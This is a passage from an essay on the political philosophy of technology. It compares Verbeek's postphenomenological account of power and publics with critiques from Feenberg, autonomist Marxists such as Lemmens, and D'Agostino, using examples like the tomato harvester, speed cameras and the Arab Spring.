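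People can, however, work on how power forms them. Here Verbeek draws on Foucault's late studies of self-mastery among Greek, Roman and early Christian writers. The modern equivalent is to use technology deliberately, whether by finding a new use for a device, choosing one of its uses over another or taking part in its design. Verbeek also wants designers to involve users, so that the "technical design of life" does not become rule by experts. He makes an exception for complete domination, where force and compulsion replace mediation.

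Verbeek (2013), in *Resistance is futile*, used this account to criticise Feenberg. He traces Feenberg's idea of power partly to Michel de Certeau, a French theorist who studied the small tactics people use to get around systems they do not control. Verbeek thinks this leaves Feenberg with a simple contest between oppression and liberation, in which technology appears as a threat from outside. He also thinks Feenberg's politics involves the blackmail that Foucault described, as though people had to choose between technocracy and democratic institutions that control technology. Verbeek still wants to democratise technology, but he wants people to do so by reshaping the technologies that shape them. He replaces resistance with critical and creative accompaniment.

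Rosenberger gives an example of how much this view of power can reveal, although he does not use it to defend Verbeek against Feenberg. Schoolchildren in the United States and Canada commonly dissect frogs in biology lessons, and campaigners have pushed for laws that let them do another assignment instead. Because the dead frog is the standard, everything else becomes an "alternative". Programmers write simulations with a digital scalpel and a dead-looking frog, and a child who declines to cut up a real one has to act as a conscientious objector. A campaigner who aims only to free children from compulsion could win the right to opt out without changing any of this.

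Rosenberger, however, concludes that the whole arrangement "must be overturned", which goes well beyond accompaniment. Verbeek's account of power does not rule this out. People whom an institution has formed can use what they learned there against it, as factory workers do when they organise a strike with colleagues they met on the shop floor. Their strike makes sense even though they have no place outside power. Foucault likewise wrote that where there is power there is resistance, and he said in a late interview that resistance comes first, because without it there would only be obedience.

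### A Marxist rejoinder

In 2015 Mithun Bantwal Rao, Joost Jongerden, Pieter Lemmens and Guido Ruivenkamp criticised both Verbeek and Feenberg from the standpoint of autonomist Marxism. This school has roots in the Italian workers' movement of the 1960s and 1970s, and holds that workers' struggles drive capitalism and that capital reacts to them.

They first argue that Verbeek attacks a straw man, a humanist who guards an essential human core against technology. The young Marx was a humanist, yet he held that human beings produce themselves through their labour and that their essence unfolds in history. He also described nature as "man's inorganic body". The four write that if one replaces "nature" with "technology" in that passage, Marx becomes Verbeek's mirror image.

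The likeness does not extend to alienation. Marx thought that people could become estranged from their essence, as factory workers do when their work reduces them to an animal-like existence. A Marxist can therefore say that a technology has formed people badly, a judgement for which Verbeek has no clear standard. But the Marxist must then say what unalienated human beings would be like, and here Verbeek's suspicion of fixed essences has some force, even against an essence that develops over time.

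Verbeek's picture of Feenberg is also inaccurate. In his 2013 response to Verbeek, Feenberg admitted that his talk of the dominating and the oppressed had been misleading and said that his project was very much in line with Verbeek's. He had never denied that technology helps to form people, but argued that it may do so in ways that benefit one social group and harm another. The struggle he describes is therefore between groups with different interests in a technical system, not between society and technology, as Verbeek had presented it.

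With that misunderstanding removed, Bantwal Rao and his colleagues see mostly a difference of emphasis between Verbeek and Feenberg. Verbeek concentrates on the people whom technology forms and Feenberg on the political process that produces the technology, but both recommend wider participation in design. Feenberg used to identify democratisation with socialism and the collective ownership of production, but in later work he looks for ways to limit the power of managers and experts within the existing system. Bantwal Rao and his colleagues doubt that this will achieve much, since companies have little reason to share decisions unless the market rewards them for it or the state forces them. They also turn the charge of blackmail back on Verbeek, because he seems to them to offer a choice between accepting capitalism and finding resistance futile.

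Their own proposal is to resist from within production. Richard Stallman started the free software movement because proprietary programs left people dependent on the companies that owned them. His "copyleft" licence allows anyone to use and change a program, as long as they pass on the same freedom with any version they distribute. Users can become producers, and because they use technology to do so, they can't be accused of fearing it. The four see a similar possibility in farming, where companies patent the genetic information in seeds but farmers might adapt the same biotechnology to local needs.

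Free software is a good example because it changed who could make and alter a product as well as how people used it. It is less clear how far the example generalises. A programmer can copy a program at almost no cost, while a worker on an assembly line cannot copy the factory. Stallman's licence also relies on copyright law, and therefore on courts and a state, which more radical Marxists regard as part of the problem. The four also acknowledge that free software did not keep business out. Companies took up open source software and built products such as Android on it.

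### Which objections Verbeek meets

Verbeek has a good answer to the general charge that he ignored power. After 2011 he could explain how power works through things without anybody giving an order, and Feenberg accepts much of this. Feenberg agrees that power is not a substance hidden behind its effects, and he finds Foucault and Latour's attempt to do without such a substance "convincing as far as it goes". But he thinks it fails in the most important case, the influence of capitalism on design. His example is the fossil fuel industry, which in his view has kept its hold on the energy system despite the evidence about climate change. Feenberg does not argue for this structural view of capitalism in the essay. He appeals instead to social scientists from Adam Smith to Thomas Piketty, which will not persuade someone who doubts that "capitalism" names a single cause.

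Feenberg's argument about designers needs only the more modest premise that experts who work for a company apply their knowledge according to criteria their employer sets. He concludes that an exclusive emphasis on designers' ethics cannot solve the problem. Verbeek's designer might want to stop lung patients from checking their condition more than twice a day, but if her firm earns money from frequent checks, a good argument about illness and identity will not be enough, and she may need the backing of a regulator, a union or a lawsuit.

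Verbeek partly answers Kaplan's complaint about liberal theory. He writes that mediations "can be explicitly designed into a technology" (quoted in Børsen 2020, *Bridging Critical Constructivism and Postphenomenology at Techno-Anthropology*), and his demand for user involvement gives that practice some democratic legitimacy. But a technology often affects people who do not use it, such as passers-by in front of camera glasses. Consulting users does not settle what these people may refuse, which is the sort of question that liberals answer with rights.

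The objections about production remain. Verbeek's account of power can explain what an assembly line does to the people who work on it, but not why the firm chose that line over another, who profits from it or who could replace it. These omissions also weaken his ethics, because the self-practices he recommends require some control over the technology. Someone who owns smart glasses can choose not to wear them, but a worker can take an explicit stance towards the assembly line and still be unable to slow it down. Verbeek's exception for complete domination does not cover her, because she can resign. How much control she has depends largely on managers, and we cannot use a theory of power that leaves out their position to decide who should have more.

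Several philosophers have since proposed combining the two schools. *Discovering Subjectivity in the Technosystem* (2020) presents them as complementary parts of a political philosophy of technology, in which postphenomenology studies how technologies form people and Feenberg's school studies the reasoning by which institutions design technologies. Postphenomenologists also make the fair point against Feenberg that people often take up technologies in ways that fall outside institutional reasoning.

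The two accounts are compatible if each describes a different part of the same process. They are less compatible as advice, because Verbeek offered accompaniment as a replacement for resistance, while Feenberg sees no need to choose between them. In *Critical Constructivism* he argues that experts sometimes listen only after the public confronts them, and that the confrontation may still aim at a better design. Residents of Flint, Michigan, noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, a scientist helping them found lead in it, and their protest turned a technical fault into a public issue. If they had regarded opposition as nonsensical, they would have been less likely to get anyone to work with them on the pipes.

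## Lemmens on capitalism, and Verbeek's account of how publics form

Pieter Lemmens, a philosopher at Radboud University in Nijmegen, was one of the four critics who accused Verbeek of offering a choice between accepting capitalism and finding resistance futile. Also in 2015, he took the argument further on his own in an article that *Foundations of Science* published online in October. Verbeek commented on the article, Lemmens replied, and the journal printed the exchange in 2017. Verbeek had asked users to work on their own relation to their devices. Lemmens doubted that individuals could do much this way, because he thought companies were using the same devices to weaken people's capacity to act together.

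### Poison and medicine

Lemmens (2015), in *Social Autonomy and Heteronomy in the Age of ICT*, starts from "cognitive capitalism", the French economist Yann Moulier-Boutang's name for an economy that profits more from knowledge, attention and feeling than from physical labor. Marxists disagree about how digital networks affect workers in such an economy. Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri are hopeful because they think these workers depend less on an employer. A factory worker needed the owner's machines, but a programmer carries her main means of production in her head and can cooperate with others online. Franco Berardi compares digital networks to an assembly line for the mind. Online information grows almost without limit while the time people have to absorb it does not, and he blames this mismatch for anxiety, depression and disorders of attention. He also thinks that constant interruption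 keeps workers from forming the solidarity they need to resist.

Lemmens mostly agrees with Berardi about the present, but finds him gloomy and complains that he offers no way to change the networks from within. Lemmens looks for one in the work of the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who calls technologies *pharmaka*, from a Greek word that means both poison and medicine. Stiegler thinks human beings lack the natural equipment of other animals and make up for it with tools, so technology is part of what they are. But a tool that supports an ability can also weaken it. Writing preserves thoughts but also lets people neglect their memories, as Socrates complains in one of Plato's dialogues. Stiegler calls the loss of knowledge and skill to machines "proletarianisation", and he thinks digital networks now do this to thinking.

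Much depends on how people take up a technology. Digital networks have an advantage over television because people who receive can also send. Lemmens counts Wikipedia, free software and peer-to-peer projects as the beginnings of a countermovement. Stiegler looks to governments and public institutions to lead it, but Lemmens considers this naive because he believes the state has joined capital in a class war against working people. He wants people to adapt technologies to what they "collectively decide to be a life worth living", and to adopt them as weapons against "an increasingly totalitarian capitalism".

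His article ends with questions, such as how people could redesign the networks to slow life down or strengthen solidarity. He does not answer them, or say which network people should reclaim first or what they should change about it.

### The empirical turn

Verbeek (2015), in *The Struggle for Technology*, objects first that all this is too abstract. He appeals to the empirical turn, which the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis described in a book of that name. In this turn, philosophers began to study particular technologies, in reaction to predecessors such as Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, who had written about modern technology as a single force that alienates people from the world. Ihde counts the turn as a step in the development of postphenomenology. Miller and Shew, in *Reimagining Philosophy and Technology, Reinventing Ihde*, think Ihde overstates its novelty, because he had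 worked that way from the start and the rest of the field moved towards him.

Verbeek argues that Lemmens applies Marxist and psychoanalytic ideas that predate the computer to "digital technologies" in general, without first asking whether they fit. He also objects that Lemmens turns technologies into "mere vehicles of capitalism". He writes that a call to arms against technologies separates human beings from them again, after philosophers had spent decades showing how closely the two belong together. He proposes a "realistic" political theory that studies how technologies help shape political engagement, power relations and social awareness.

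Verbeek's complaint about abstraction is fair, since Lemmens does not examine any device or program in detail. But Verbeek also quotes phrases about the mind's integration into "the digital circuits of capital" as Lemmens's own firm claims. They come from Lemmens's summary of Berardi, whom he then criticises for seeing only the negative side. Verbeek remarks that it is not always clear when Lemmens is speaking for himself, but it is fairly clear that he is not doing so here.

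Verbeek's charge that Lemmens separates humans and technology is much weaker. When Verbeek quotes Lemmens's sentence about weapons, he replaces the words "in the sense of Gilles Deleuze" with an ellipsis. Deleuze, a French philosopher, had written that people facing new forms of control should neither fear nor hope but look for new weapons. Lemmens was recommending digital technologies as those weapons, which would make little sense if he regarded them as the enemy.

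### Lemmens's answer

Lemmens made the same point in his reply. He wanted to fight capitalism *with* its technologies, and had never called for a fight against them. He also rejected Verbeek's description of Stiegler's view as dialectical. In a Hegelian dialectic, a later stage overcomes the conflict of an earlier one. A pharmakon remains poisonous however well people use it, so they must keep treating its effects, and their autonomy always depends on something outside them.

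Lemmens and Verbeek hardly disagree about the nature of human beings. Both hold that technologies help to make people who they are and that criticism has to start from there. Lemmens also agrees with Verbeek that technologies are the media of politics. Verbeek concludes from this that people should stop thinking of technologies as weapons, whereas Lemmens holds that politics is struggle and that these media are worth struggling over because everyone has to live in them.

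Lemmens conceded that Berardi's diagnosis is fairly reductionist and that his own article contains no close analysis of particular technologies. He then accused postphenomenologists of being unrealistic in turn. He wrote that they usually study technologies in isolation from the economy that produces them, and describe what the newest products do to consumers without asking how the economy produced those consumers. He also found surprisingly little work on new media in postphenomenology, even though mediation is its central idea.

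He also made a more scholarly objection to Verbeek's call for a return "to the things themselves". The phrase is a slogan of the phenomenologist Edmund Husserl, who meant acts of consciousness, not objects such as phones. The objection is historically correct, but it isn't a reason to stop studying such objects.

Lemmens has weaker support for his claim that the disempowering effects of digital networks currently "far outweigh" the empowering ones. He cites books by critics of the internet, including Nicholas Carr and Eli Pariser. Such books can show that the harms are real, but showing that they far outweigh the benefits would require measuring both.

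### The "Facebook revolutions"

Verbeek gives thin evidence that information technologies can also create political awareness. He points to the "Facebook revolutions" in Iran, Egypt and Tunisia and to "the Tahrir square protests in Turkey". Tahrir Square is in Cairo, so those protests were part of the Egyptian revolution he had just listed. He probably meant the 2013 protests around Taksim Square in Istanbul. The mistake does not affect his reasoning, but it is awkward because his essay criticises someone else for paying too little attention to the facts.

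Bats, Valkenburg and Verbeek (2015), in *A virtual mediated man, a new perception of democracy*, note how often people cite the Arab Spring to show that digital technologies can serve collective action. Verbeek adds a caveat in his comment on Lemmens, citing Evgeny Morozov's *The Net Delusion* (2011) as a reason not to overestimate what social media contributed. Morozov published the book in January 2011, before the crowds gathered in Tahrir Square, and much of his scepticism concerned the Iranian protests of 2009. He also went beyond warning about exaggeration, arguing that authoritarian governments use the internet to watch their opponents and spread propaganda. If protesters can find one another on a network and the police can find them there too, the network is both poison and medicine, much as Stiegler would have predicted.

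In his reply, Lemmens cited the political theorist Jodi Dean, who attributes the success of the Occupy movement less to social media than to "the physical amassing of people outside". He thought the same was true of the other revolts of 2011. Egypt offers a rough test, because the government cut off most of the country's internet access for several days at the end of January 2011 and the protests continued. They could evidently go on without Facebook once they had begun, but we can't infer from this whether they would have begun without it. To find out, researchers would have to ask protesters how they heard about the first demonstrations and what persuaded them to go. Verbeek recommends this sort of detailed study but neither carries one out nor cites one.

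### Can the study of a device reveal a monopoly?

Verbeek grants that people increasingly depend on companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, but in the same sentence he turns to the new forms of social agency that their products make possible. The best evidence that his approach could deal with concentrated ownership is in his 2012 essay on the politics of things, where he retells a case from the American political theorist Langdon Winner.

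Engineers developed a machine that harvested tomatoes quickly and cheaply. A farmer who bought one could sell tomatoes for much less, so other farmers had to buy one or go out of business. Few could afford to, and farms merged to share the cost. The machine also crushed soft tomatoes, so growers switched to firmer varieties with less taste. An analysis that starts from this one machine can therefore explain why fewer and larger farms grow tomatoes.

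But the explanation depends on the price of the machine and on competition between farms, neither of which is part of a farmer's experience of driving a harvester. Ihde's four relations would describe that experience. Winner explained more because he also looked at the farmer's finances and at the neighbours.

Digital products are harder to study in this way. A messaging app works the same for its user whether its owner has many competitors or has bought them all. Nobody can tell from looking at a pair of Meta's glasses that the company dominates the market. A researcher can find clues in a device, such as a compulsory account or traffic to a server in another country, but beyond that she needs sales figures, contracts and ownership records. Verbeek could welcome such research, since he says only that the political significance of a technology "cannot be reduced" to the system that produced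 it, but his method gives her no particular reason to do it.

### How an issue gathers a public

Verbeek set out his own political theory five years later in *Politicizing Postphenomenology* (2020), a chapter in Miller and Shew's edited volume. According to D'Agostino (2025), in *Technology, Labor, and Living Body*, Verbeek's central question is how far people can organise technological societies democratically. The part of his answer about power follows his earlier account, while the newer part, about publics, builds on the American pragmatist John Dewey.

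In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey distinguished private from public matters by their consequences. An agreement between two people is private if it affects only them. If it seriously affects others who had no part in it, those others form a public when they recognise this and want something done about it. On this view, different publics form around different issues, rather than a country having one permanent public with opinions on everything. Some of these publics dissolve when somebody has dealt with the issue.

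The sociologist Noortje Marres and Bruno Latour have both developed this idea. In *The analytical space where 'publics' meet 'problems'*, Carrigan (2019) quotes a passage in which Marres warns against assuming that issues are simply "out there" for experts to identify, because the people concerned also have to mobilise. In *Issues serve as occasions for public involvement in politics*, Marres adds that it can be hard to tell whether an issue produced its public or the public made it possible to state the issue.

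Verbeek adds, in a passage Rosenberger quotes, that technologies help to shape both the issues and the publics. They affect how people perceive the world, and therefore what they become concerned about. An example from Verbeek's 2012 essay shows how this might work, although he used it there to criticise Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want designers to "nudge" people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

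In the example, airbags, anti-lock brakes and strong bodywork make drivers feel safe, most cars can easily go at twice the speed limit, and motorways are wide. All this invites people to drive too fast, and many do so without much thought. A speed camera turns this speeding, which drivers hardly notice, into an event with a date, a place and a fine. Drivers who have paid such fines share a grievance, and they can find one another on websites that show photographs of cameras people have shot, torn down or set on fire. They have become a public whose issue is the freedom of motorists.

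The technology has also influenced what this public leaves out. The photographs draw attention to the camera, but not to the car that made speeding so easy. People who live beside the road are affected too, but they receive no letter when someone speeds past. They may need accident figures or their own speed meter to show that they have a common problem. Verbeek suggests compulsory speed limiters, provided that such technologies have enough democratic support. That would change the issue again, from a dispute between drivers and the police to a question about what manufacturers may sell.

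Verbeek's account of how publics form improves on his chapter for the Onlife Initiative, which treated the citizen mainly as a careful user of devices. Dewey's public consists of people affected by something, and Verbeek can explain why some of them learn that they are affected while others never do. This matters for passers-by filmed by camera glasses, because they cannot object together to recordings they do not know about.

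Verbeek is less able to explain which public will get its way. Motorists have the support of car manufacturers, which have a commercial interest in selling fast cars. Companies also own many of the platforms on which publics now form. Verbeek can describe how a platform's ranking of posts makes one issue prominent and hides another, but he would need to discuss property to explain why the company is allowed to change that ranking overnight without asking anyone.

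The political influence of technology does not always go unnoticed. In *Frontstaging nonhumans*, Marres observes that many studies attribute the political influence of objects to people's failure to notice it. Yet campaigns for greener homes put household technologies on billboards and in the press, and speed cameras are just as conspicuous. In 2012 Verbeek looked to artists to reveal the hidden politics of things, but there is little left for them to reveal in cases like these.

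### Arendt and the space for politics

Another part of the 2020 chapter is about the places where people meet as citizens. The political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished between labour, which keeps people alive; work, which produces lasting things; and action, in which people who differ from one another speak and act together. According to D'Agostino, Verbeek objects that Arendt almost overlooks how much action depends on work, since citizens need a public space and somebody has to build it. He applies this to smart cities and social media, which also affect the boundary between private and public life.

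Melis Baş takes the Arendtian side of this much further. Her doctoral dissertation, *Technological Mediation of Politics*, criticises political philosophers of technology for concentrating on power. She follows Arendt in treating politics as something people do when they make sense of a shared world together, and she develops the argument in a book, *Technopolitical Mediation* (2026).

Arendt examined the conditions under which people acted in her own time, and her example can also correct a common use of her work. People who write about social media often treat her description of political action as a fixed test and ask whether Facebook or Twitter passes it. But she wrote before these media existed, and if Verbeek is right, they may have changed what acting politically involves. It therefore makes sense to look first at the conditions under which people act now. However, a philosopher who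 gives up the fixed test still needs some way to tell a new form of political action from a decline of the old one.

### Heidegger's question returns

*Beyond the means?* (2025), a critique from Radboud University, traces this difficulty over standards to the empirical turn. Heidegger thought the essence of modern technology was a way of seeing in which everything shows up as a resource to order and use. Ihde and Verbeek rejected this as too general. The paper argues that the rejection undermines their own normative aims. It also argues that their theory of mediation is no real alternative to the view of technology as a neutral instrument, and shows how much that view still appeals to people.

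This criticism is partly right. A designer who follows Verbeek's advice treats a device's influence on its users as something else to adjust until the result is good. When Verbeek suggests limiting how often lung patients check their condition, he is using technology as a means to a better life, even if he describes its effects on them subtly. Still, Heidegger gives people a reason to worry about treating patients as material to manage, but it is hard to see how he would help them decide how often patients should check.

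### Who are "people"?

D'Agostino considers the 2020 chapter groundbreaking but objects to its use of the word "people", which he counts 61 times. Nobody in history, he argues, has been simply a person. Individuals encounter a technology as workers, owners or civilians in a war zone, and its effects on them depend on that position. Satellite technology, for example, is good for a travel blogger, a lost driver and the American military, but bad for the Pakistani civilian when a drone uses it to attack him.

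This is a strong criticism of a theory about publics. In the speed camera example, "people affected by traffic" includes a commuter who can afford the fines, a delivery driver whose employer sets the schedule, and a child who lives by the road. They do not have the same chance of becoming a public, and Dewey's definition covers everyone affected without addressing who has the time and money to organise. D'Agostino points out that Ihde had at least noticed the role of money in science. Leonardo and Galileo won the support of princes by offering them instruments of war, and Ihde wrote that modern science has military and industrial backing.

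D'Agostino goes further and argues that Verbeek mistakes an effect for a cause. In his view, the way people interact politically depends first on how their society organises labour, and only then on technology. Even if a company designs a platform to keep users online as long as possible, he says, we learn very little from this about how they relate to one another. He thinks the system of production that the platform helps to maintain determines those relations, and that users' political conflicts on the platform are part of that system's ideology.

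If disputes over particular technologies were merely surface effects of capitalism, it would be hard to explain why countries with similar economies handle the same technology so differently. Germany and the Netherlands are both capitalist countries with car owners and car dealers, but only the Netherlands has a general speed limit on its motorways. Residents beside a road cannot use such a theory to judge whether their own dispute is worth having. The theory is also very difficult to test, since no discovery about a particular platform could count against it.

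Rosenberger prefers to make up for what postphenomenology lacks by combining it with other theories, and he lists colleagues who have borrowed from Arendt, Feenberg or the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He also thinks the school's pragmatism obliges its members to take part in practical politics, a challenge he says they have not yet met.

Borrowing is also difficult because the theories are not always compatible. A postphenomenologist could study why drivers feel safe at high speed while a follower of Feenberg studied who wrote the safety standards for cars, and each could use the other's results. D'Agostino would reject that arrangement, because he wants the analysis of labour to come first and to determine what the drivers' experience means. A postphenomenologist who borrowed his theory would therefore have to give up Verbeek's claim that the politics of a technology cannot be reduced to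 the system that produced it.
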